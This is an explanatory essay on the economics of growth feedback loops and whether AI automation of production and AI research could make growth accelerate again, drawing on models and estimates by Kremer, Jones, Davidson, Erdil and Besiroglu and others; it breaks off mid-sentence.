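# Could AI restart accelerating economic growth by improving itself and acquiring resources?

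## How economic growth sped up in the past and why it stopped speeding up

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of the goods and services people produce. Economists measure this value with gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world, and they divide by population to roughly gauge living standards. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago, doubling took roughly 3,000 years, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

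Economic growth sped up a great deal over the long run, then stopped speeding up in the richest countries. One prominent explanation for both changes is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. The loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children. Economists have taken a new interest in this explanation because AI might fill the role that additional people once played.

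### Ideas and increasing returns

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Every farmer can use the idea of a plough at once, even though two farmers cannot use the same plough at the same time. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, takes from earlier work by Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer the point that the cost of inventing a technology does not depend on how many people use it.

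Building a second farm identical to the first, with as much land and as many workers and tools, doubles output. Nobody has to invent anything, because the second farm can use the same know-how. Economists call this constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling ordinary inputs such as land, labor and tools doubles output. If the know-how improves as well, output more than doubles. In the standard formula, where technology multiplies everything else, doubling both the inputs and the technology quadruples output. Ordinary inputs and ideas taken together therefore have increasing returns.

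Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if an economy can use its output to get more of the inputs. Inputs that can be increased this way are called accumulable. Machines are accumulable, but land mostly is not. For most of history people were accumulable too, because more food allowed more of them to survive.

### The loop from people to ideas and back

Kremer built a model of the loop from two assumptions. The first, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until income per person falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people invent twice as much.

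Output in the model depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land. If land accounts for a third of production, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1 percent improvement in technology lets the land support 3 percent more people before income per person falls back to where it started. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to the growth rate of technology. Because technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself.

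That kind of growth is very unusual. Suppose a quantity starts at size 1 and takes 100 years to reach 2. The table shows how many years each later doubling takes under three rules.

| Kind of growth | What happens each year | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same amount is added | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Exponential | The same percentage is added | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
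| Hyperbolic | The percentage rises in proportion to size | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

The hyperbolic doublings never add up to more than 200 years, however many there are, so the equation goes to infinity at year 200. Such a date is called a singularity, and it is a sign that the equation must fail earlier. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking.

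Kremer's evidence is a table of world population from one million BC to 1990. In 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. By the year 1 there were 170 million, growing by 0.056 percent a year. The population reached 900 million by 1800, when it was growing by 0.58 percent a year, and 3 billion by 1960, when it was growing by 2 percent. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth. If technology had improved independently of population, that figure should have been zero.

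Many things rose over those millennia, though, so a correlation between two rising series is weak evidence of cause. Kremer's other test avoids this problem by comparing separate regions. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent faster, the largest region should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions would fall in that order by chance only 1 time in 120.

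The result is striking, but it rests on only five regions, which differed in more than size. The model also matches the ranking of the regions better than the quantities. When Kremer calibrated it to the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, while the estimated density was 0.36.

The loop operates across whatever population shares ideas, which is now roughly the world. Ideas cross borders, so the loop doesn't imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones today. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use other people's inventions.

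### How the loop broke

Population growth peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since. In Kremer's fuller model, the wealth produced by the accelerating loop was enough to end it, without any outside shock. Families can only grow so fast, while technology in the loop improves faster and faster, so technology eventually outpaces births and income per person starts to rise. Rising income at first means more surviving children, but at high incomes it lowers birth rates, because parents give up more pay to spend time on children and invest more in each child's education, and women have better-paid alternatives to raising children. This fall in birth rates is called the demographic transition.

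Davidson dates the break in the richer countries to around 1880. The rest of the world followed much later. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. From then on, extra output made people richer but no longer led to more people, so labour was no longer an input that accumulated as output grew.

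Growth then stayed steady for a long time. In his longer study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson reports that output per person in the leading economies has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with some signs of a recent slowdown. Roodman puts the American average since 1820 at 1.7 percent.

Steadiness is harder to explain than it looks. The number of researchers rose exponentially over the same decades, and in Kremer's simple model that should have made growth faster and faster. The economist Charles Jones proposed an answer in 1995, with an equation for new ideas that most later work on AI and growth has borrowed. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads:

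dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- L is the number of people doing research, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much, because they tread on each other's toes.
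- β (beta) is the degree to which ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

When β is zero and λ is 1, this is Kremer's simple model, in which a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers improves technology by a smaller and smaller percentage over time. Technology growth then stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, and it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is also called the returns to research, often written r. It is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort permanently rises by 1 percent.

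The best-known estimate of β comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Roodman quotes their figure of 3.1 for the American economy as a whole. If λ is 1, research effort then has to rise by 3.1 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year. Each time technology doubles, the next 1 percent of growth takes about 8.6 times as much research effort as before. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Roodman repeated the calculation with consumer prices instead of wages and got a β of 4.

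Jones's theory explains steady growth by a coincidence that cannot last, because the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. Davidson still gives the theory about a 75 percent chance of being the right explanation of the modern period, and concludes that growth will slow as population growth does. Roodman is less satisfied with it, because American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while income growth barely changed. A defender of Jones can answer that growth depends on the number of researchers, and that a rising share of people went into research. That answer explains the past, but the theory still predicts a slowdown once the share stops rising.

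Some economists doubt that growth has been exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, as in the top row of the table above, and that the size of the yearly step increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) defend the same view with further tests. If they are right, the percentage rate of productivity growth has fallen between those increases, and growth has departed further from its past acceleration than the usual figure of 2 percent suggests.

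Growth could still have accelerated in the past even if β was above 3. In a Malthusian world, a 1 percent improvement in technology lets population grow by 1 percent divided by land's share of production. If that share is a tenth, population can grow by 10 percent, so the number of inventors grows much faster than ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1, growth accelerates as long as β is smaller than one divided by land's share. Roodman's illustrative economy has a share of a tenth and hence a limit of 10, far above any β that Bloom and colleagues found. With Kremer's generous share of a third, however, the limit is 3, and a β of 3.1 is slightly too high for acceleration. There is also no strong reason to think that evidence from American laboratories after 1930 shows how hard ideas were to find in the Bronze Age.

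### How far to trust the record

The theory is less certain because nobody knows how fast the ancient economy grew. Researchers estimate early world output by multiplying estimated population by a guess at income per person. Roodman assumes $400 a year per person for 10,000 BC and before, then fills most of the gaps up to 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. This method makes income per person fall after the Black Death, when historians think that European survivors grew richer. The population figures are uncertain too, and Roodman borrows error margins for them of plus or minus 100 percent in 10,000 BC, 75 percent in the year 1 and 25 percent in 1700.

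The various series are also not independent checks on one another, because they share population data. DeLong (1998) made the first estimates of output over a million years, using Kremer's population figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Angus Maddison's later series relies on the same 1978 population atlas that Kremer used for everything before 1500. The two series can still disagree about whether incomes rose or fell. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per person rises from $404 to $494 by DeLong's method but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures.

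Roodman fitted a curve to these numbers anyway, with more statistical care than anyone before. In the fitted equation, the growth rate of output depends on the level of output, and random shocks at every moment affect later growth. The preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is an elasticity of 0.55. This means that 1 percent more output goes with a growth rate 0.55 percent (not percentage points) higher, so when output doubles, the growth rate increases by nearly half. When the equation is projected forward, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

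Errors in the ancient data matter less than one would expect. When Roodman shrank or inflated all the estimates in line with their error margins, the median predicted year of the explosion moved only between 2043 and 2050. The shape of the curve is less well supported. Growth ran above the fitted path through the nineteenth century and has fallen further and further below it since 1960, a pattern that random shocks should not produce. The equation also puts the chance that output never explodes at about one in 10^69. That figure reflects how little else the equation's form permits, and it should not be read as a forecast.

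Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the sources and found almost no support for a single accelerating trend before the industrial revolution. Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer had argued that random errors would hide the pattern, since a count that is too low makes later growth look too fast, but this defence does not help much if the figures are someone's guess at a smooth curve. Garfinkel thinks a one-time jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well. He adds that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data.

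In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel argues mostly against a growth rate strictly proportional to the economy's size, whereas any positive link between size and growth rate is enough for acceleration. He conceded that the acceleration may have come in episodes. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in the same discussion that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are close to worthless, but noted that growth plainly accelerated after 1500, when the data are good. Discarding the earlier figures also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against a continuous trend. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky judges the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to such a trend, and a stronger claim is hard to support. The case for the loop rests mainly on the logic of nonrival ideas, the isolated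 regions and the last five centuries.

Davidson describes one of the rival accounts, by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, in which technology improves slowly until methods that need little land become profitable. The economy then switches to those methods, and growth rises once. Davidson grants that if something like this happened, history gives less reason to expect machines that produce ideas to speed growth up again.

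However, a history of separate jumps does not rule out another one. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of output as three modes of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry was fully established. The fit has an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, although it also has more parameters to adjust. In the model, the industrial mode becomes dominant in 2020, but world output still takes 20 years or more to double. Hanson estimated that if another jump resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double every week or two, and a later version of Hanson's estimate shortens this to days. Both figures extrapolate from a handful of past transitions, one of which was still under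 way by the model's own dating.

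## What it would mean for AI to close the loop

The old loop stopped working because extra output no longer led to extra people. AI would close it again if three links held at once:

- Output buys AI. People spend part of what the economy produces on chips, data centres and electricity, and get more AI systems in return.
- AI produces ideas. Those systems do research, including research on chips and on AI itself.
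- Ideas raise output. The economy produces more from the same land, machines and workers.

The extra output then pays for more AI, and the cycle repeats. AI labour, meaning all the work that AI systems do, would be an accumulable input because anyone with money could get more of it.

Even if all three links work, growth accelerates only if each turn of the loop raises output by a larger percentage than the turn before. Suppose an invention raises output by 1 percent, and after one full turn of the loop the extra AI has raised it by another 0.5 percent. The next turn adds 0.25 percent, the one after that 0.125 percent, and the total never exceeds about 2 percent. If every turn added the same percentage, growth would continue at a steady rate. Much of the economics of AI and growth is about which of these cases an automated economy would fall into.

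### Faster growth without a closed loop

AI could raise output a great deal without closing the loop. For instance, it might bring a one-time gain, with growth returning to its old rate once firms have adopted the technology. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years. Even if AI doubled output, the economy would then grow no faster than it did before AI if nothing further changed. Economists call a one-time gain a level effect and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect.

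Growth could also settle at a higher but steady rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from Epoch AI, describes a model that Hanson published in 2001. Output in that model grows by 4.3 percent a year until machines take over most jobs, and then by about 40 percent a year, roughly the rate at which computers improve. Growth is usually called explosive if it reaches 30 percent a year. At that pace, Davidson calculates, the electrification of Britain and America would have taken 7 years instead of the 70 between 1880 and 1950. But the growth rate in Hanson's model rises once and then stays constant, so even growth this fast would not prove that acceleration was sustaining itself.

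An intelligence explosion, conversely, could happen with little involvement from the wider economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest case, in which AI has fully automated AI research and the number of chips is fixed. Better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. This can continue without anyone selling or building anything. AI might become far more capable this way while world output kept growing by 3 percent a year, at least until people used the new systems outside the laboratory.

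### Labour that output can buy

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) imagines that Google announces tomorrow a robot that can do any human worker's tasks for less money. The labour supply would then be the number of human workers plus the number of robots. Since people could invest output in building more robots, more output would again lead to more labour. Growth accelerated the last time this was true, so Davidson expects it to accelerate again by default, although he calls the scenario an extreme fiction.

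Davidson has another version of the argument that doesn't depend on this disputed account of the distant past. If someone handed out excellent laptops a billion at a time, starting with the workers who would gain most from them, Davidson points out that after ten billion, the next billion would add almost nothing, because there would be nobody left to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is why a country cannot grow quickly forever just by buying machines. If some of the machines were AI systems that could use the laptops, the shortage of users would disappear.

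In the standard models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, the critical number is often the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. When it is above 1, enough machines can completely replace any worker, though the number needed may be very large, and many of these models predict explosive growth. This prediction doesn't depend on population figures from before 1500, so someone who rejects all those figures would still need to explain what is wrong with the models, or why they would fail once machines could replace people. The second objection is reasonable, because nobody has been able to test the models under such conditions.

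The AI that Davidson has in mind would have to replace people in most jobs, including advanced scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. The models predict explosive growth for realistic parameter values if AI automates all the work in both production and research, but only for some realistic values if it automates just one of the two. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that Davidson discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily. Keeping growth high requires either continually automating more tasks or automating all of them.

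One objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, so even an enormous number of AI researchers might achieve little. Davidson replies that the models already include this difficulty. In them, output buys more researchers, so research effort grows faster and faster and outpaces the rising difficulty of finding each new idea. He also checked whether harder research, rather than falling birth rates, might have ended the earlier acceleration in growth. The models suggest that it did not, and that growth would have kept accelerating despite the diminishing returns economists observed if population had kept rising with output through the twentieth century. This defence is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the same family of models that is in dispute. Davidson accepts that harder research could be the true explanation.

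The economists whose opinions Davidson reviewed were much more sceptical. In the most thorough survey of long-run growth forecasts he could find, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the organisers showed the experts growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not ask them about AI. Davidson gave more weight to tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data on productivity, wages and investment. Five of the seven tests gave evidence against explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it might arrive around 2100. The data ended in 2014, too early to show much about current AI.

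Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. His central estimate was 25 to 30 percent, which he called unstable. He got the 10 percent by multiplying two lower bounds: a 30 percent chance that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time, and a one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Only the second still bears on the question, because the first was a 2021 guess about AI progress.

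### Three ways to reach explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu separate the general argument into three mechanisms, which need different assumptions. One is the closed loop. They also show that output could surge because people make a great many copies of AI workers, or because AI automates many tasks within a few years. Neither of these two mechanisms requires new ideas about how to produce things.

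Their condition for the closed loop is short enough to derive here. Let r be the returns to research, as before, and let d be the percentage by which output rises when every accumulable input rises by 1 percent and technology stays the same. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and people put the extra into both production and research. The additional machines and AI workers raise output by d percent, and the additional research eventually raises it by r percent. The loop brings back more than went in if:

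r + d > 1

For the American economy as a whole, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that r is about 0.32, so d has to be above 0.68 for the loop to close. If AI can replace all human labour, people can copy whole factories along with their workforce, and d should be close to 1, minus the weight in production of land and other inputs that nobody can make more of. The loop would close as long as those fixed inputs had a weight below about 0.32. Today human labour alone has a weight of about 0.6, so d is at most 0.4. Even on the generous assumption that output could buy research effort freely, r and d would add up to only 0.72, which is below the required 1.

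Copying AI workers is a simpler mechanism. Erdil and Besiroglu take an ordinary formula for output, with a weight of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on machines, and hold technology constant. Doubling both the workers and the machines would double output, but people can't double the human workforce just by investing more. They could invest part of each year's output in more AI workers and the machines those workers use, and the larger output would allow a larger investment the following year.

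How fast the economy grows then depends mainly on what an AI worker costs and how much people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost from the price of chips in 2023 and a guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. AI software as efficient as the brain would need about $15,000 worth of computing to do one person's work. In their formula, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows by at least 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs about $15,000 or less. Western countries have often saved 20 percent of their output, and East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

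The estimate only just passes the test, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, each AI worker costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that so much demand would cause. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in a little over eight years. By the same estimates, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the American labour force of 165 million, so output could surge only if people manufactured far more chips.

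Because technology stands still in this example, output grows only in proportion to inputs, and growth is fast but steady. Doubling the number of AI workers also doesn't add consumers, as doubling the population would, so the same people have to find a use for twice as much of everything, with no new products to buy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI could not speed up research. But they argue that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their own country would multiply output many times over in most countries without any new inventions, if there were enough resources.

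Rapid automation could have a large effect even if people still had to do some of the work. Suppose AI does 90 percent of all tasks so cheaply that they no longer limit production. Everybody who used to do those tasks moves to the remaining 10 percent, which now get ten times as much labour each. How much output rises depends on how well tasks can substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, at which abundance in one task makes up only poorly for scarcity in another, output rises a hundredfold. A factor of ten comes from the extra labour, and another factor of ten comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting production.

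Even a hundredfold rise would be a one-time increase in output, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Growth would average 58 percent a year if it took ten years, but about 6 percent if it took 80. The hundredfold figure also assumes that AI does unlimited work on every task it can do. If AI could add only nine times the previous input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as the least robust of their three mechanisms.

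Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all the tasks that people do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed a wider range of models and also found that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would have a dramatic effect on growth even without automated research. All of these results concern an economy in which AI can do almost everything, so they don't show how much automation it would take for the loop to start accelerating.

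### How much automation would be enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines this question. Anton Korinek, one of the four economists who wrote it, did this work at the University of Virginia and has since joined an institute run by the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses "explosive" for growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, rather than growth at a particular rate such as 30 percent a year.

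Their model starts from an economy without AI workers. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Output rises by 1 percent directly, and people invest some of the extra output in machines, which raises output further. Human labour has a weight of 0.6 in production and doesn't increase in response, so output rises by 1 / 0.6, or 1.67 percent, in total. Some of that output pays for laboratory equipment. If equipment has a weight of 0.1 in research, then 1.67 percent more equipment raises research effort by about 0.17 percent. With the β of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, that effort improves technology by a further 0.05 percent, about a twentieth of the original improvement. For growth to explode, equipment's weight in research would have to exceed 3.1 × 0.6, or 1.86, which is almost 19 times the 0.1 assumed for today's economy.

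AI changes this calculation by adding new loops. The amount of AI labour depends on the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software, so a 1 percent improvement in any one of these provides 1 percent more AI labour. The AI labour then works in four parts of the economy: research on AI software, research on computer hardware, research on everything else, and the production of goods and services. Growth becomes explosive in the calibrated model if:

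1 × (software research) + 5 × (hardware research) + 0.53 × (general research) + 1 × (production) > 1

Each name in brackets stands for the share of the human tasks in that activity that AI has automated, from 0 to 1. The left side is the amount of AI labour that one turn brings back for each 1 percent that went in. The weak loop through laboratory equipment does not appear in it. Following an extra 1 percent of AI labour through each activity explains the coefficients:

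- Software research has a coefficient of 1 because its returns to research are set at 1. If AI does half the tasks, the extra labour raises research effort by 0.5 percent. Software becomes 0.5 percent more efficient, and the same chips provide 0.5 percent more AI labour.
- Hardware research has a coefficient of 5 because chips have improved very quickly for the effort that went into them. Each lasting 1 percent of extra research effort has eventually made computing hardware about 5 percent better.
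- General research has returns of only 0.32, and it increases AI labour indirectly, by raising output that people can spend on chips. As in the economy without AI, reinvestment magnifies the gain by 1/0.6, and 0.32 divided by 0.6 is 0.53.
- Production has a coefficient of 1 because two effects cancel out. Labour's weight of 0.6 reduces the direct gain in output, and reinvestment then magnifies it by 1/0.6. Automating a tenth of the tasks therefore brings back 0.1 percent more output and 0.1 percent more chips.

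The software and hardware loops run through technology alone, while the other two run through output and investment. The loops' effects add up, so no single loop has to be strong enough to make growth explode by itself. In money terms, growth explodes when a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

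If AI automated all of production but no research, the sum would be exactly 1, which gives the fast but steady growth that comes from copying AI workers. The sum would also be exactly 1 if AI automated all of software research and nothing else, and any automation elsewhere would raise it above 1. Automating all general research, from medicine to materials science, would contribute only 0.53, so by this calibration it would not reach the threshold unless AI also did some of the work of making AI, chips or ordinary goods. In hardware research, automating a little over a fifth of the tasks would be enough.

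More realistically, AI might do half the tasks in software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. The table compares this case with one in which AI also does 10 percent of the tasks in hardware research.

| Activity | Coefficient | Share automated | Contribution | Share with more hardware research | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
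| Hardware research | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.50 |
| General research | 0.53 | 5% | 0.03 | 5% | 0.03 |
| Production | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Sum | | | 0.83 | | 1.08 |

Automating another five percentage points of hardware research makes the difference between growth that settles down and growth that keeps accelerating. If AI automated the same share of tasks in all four activities, the threshold would be 13 percent, because the coefficients sum to 7.53 and 1 divided by 7.53 is 0.13.

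Automation would speed up growth even below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks throughout the economy would double the steady rate of growth. Each additional percentage point would have a larger effect as the sum approaches 1, just as a loop that returns 0.5 per turn doubles an initial gain and one that returns 0.9 multiplies it by ten. An observer who saw growth double might therefore have little idea whether that was the whole effect of AI or the economy was most of the way to an explosion.

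The condition determines whether growth explodes, but the timing depends on how fast the different parts of the loop move. Davidson and colleagues simulated the model using recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of tasks automated elsewhere, it reaches a singularity within about six years. With automation uniform across the model, it takes 16 years if 15 percent of tasks are automated and 9 years if 20 percent are. The software case is the fastest even though its sum is 1.33, lower than the 1.51 for uniform automation at 20 percent. This is probably because AI software was already improving so quickly. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the explosion can take many decades.

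These dates are not forecasts. The authors acknowledge that the simulated paths involve unrealistic rates of investment, and they call the six-year result an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. Ord, who focuses on how long each turn of the loop takes, finds that growth towards a singularity is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest.

The formula also assumes that each task keeps a fixed weight in the result, however much of the other tasks gets done. Doubling AI's work would then always raise the result by the same percentage, even if the work left to people had become the main bottleneck. When Davidson and colleagues allow for such bottlenecks, the loops weaken as AI labour becomes abundant, and growth still explodes only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

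The coefficients are uncertain because the returns to research had to be estimated from evidence outside frontier AI development. The 13 percent threshold depends mostly on the returns to hardware research. If those were 2 instead of 5, the threshold for uniform automation would rise to 22 percent, which is still within reach. Cutting software returns from 1 to 0.5 would raise the uniform threshold only to 14 percent, but it would eliminate the six-year scenario: fully automated software research would contribute 0.5 and the 5 percent of automation elsewhere would add 0.33, for a total of 0.83, short of the required 1. Researchers disagree about whether the true figure for software is above or below 1.

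## Whether AI can keep improving AI

In 1965, long before anyone estimated returns to software research, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion. This is a self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time. Good's paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", makes the argument in four steps:

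1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The fourth doesn't follow, because gains can shrink with each round of improvement, as they can in the economy. If the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the next improvement is 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Progress could also slow if the gains stayed equal but each took longer than the last. *The Economics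 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection. An explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if research needs something that the machines can't supply.

In Good's defense, a better designer also finds hard problems easier. The outcome therefore depends on whether the machines' ability to do research grows faster from one generation to the next than the difficulty of the next improvement.

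Recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, has already begun. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time to train a language model by 1 percent. A self-sustaining acceleration is much harder to achieve, because progress must keep speeding up without more chips or human researchers.

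### What the returns to software research decide

Most of the economic work on this question concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. When AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to this efficiency. If A stands for efficiency, it can therefore replace L in Jones's equation for new ideas:

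dA/dt = δ A^λ A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ A^(λ−β). This rate rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, so progress accelerates on fixed hardware if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months and λ were 1.

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | What happens in the end |
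|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.26 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 | The equation reaches infinity after 7.5 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | The equation reaches infinity after 3.4 years |

Whether r exceeds 1 makes a large difference in the long run, but the difference would be hard to notice at first. Three doublings take about 31 months if r is 1.26 and 36 months if r is exactly 1, so an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one case for the other.

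### Estimates of the returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. For instance, if software efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of researchers, so r is 2.

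Eth and Davidson considered several measures of software progress. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14, not counting improvements that developers make after the main training run. The cost of running an equally good language model halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a halving time of 6 months, between the two language-model figures, and concluded that software progress was probably outpacing the growth in research effort.

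Dividing one growth rate by the other estimates the returns correctly only if software has been improving at a constant percentage rate. If progress was slowing while research effort grew steadily, the division overstates the returns, because some of the progress came from easy discoveries that researchers cannot make again. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that this shortcut probably overstates the returns substantially in computer chess, the field with the best data. Their estimate for chess, from the program Stockfish, was 0.83. They also studied four other kinds of software, including solvers for logic puzzles and for linear programming, a standard method of planning under constraints. Only the logic-puzzle solvers had a 90 percent interval entirely above 1.

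*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) combined estimates of software progress with counts of published papers, used as a measure of research effort. Its central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The table includes two of these estimates, with ranges from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

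| Source | Software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Logic solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of AI | 1 to 4 |
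| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network. These came from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing since late 2022. In continuously compounded terms, computing grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. With a weight of two-thirds on computing, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.96, roughly half the figure from counting language papers. This method leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise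 the estimate.

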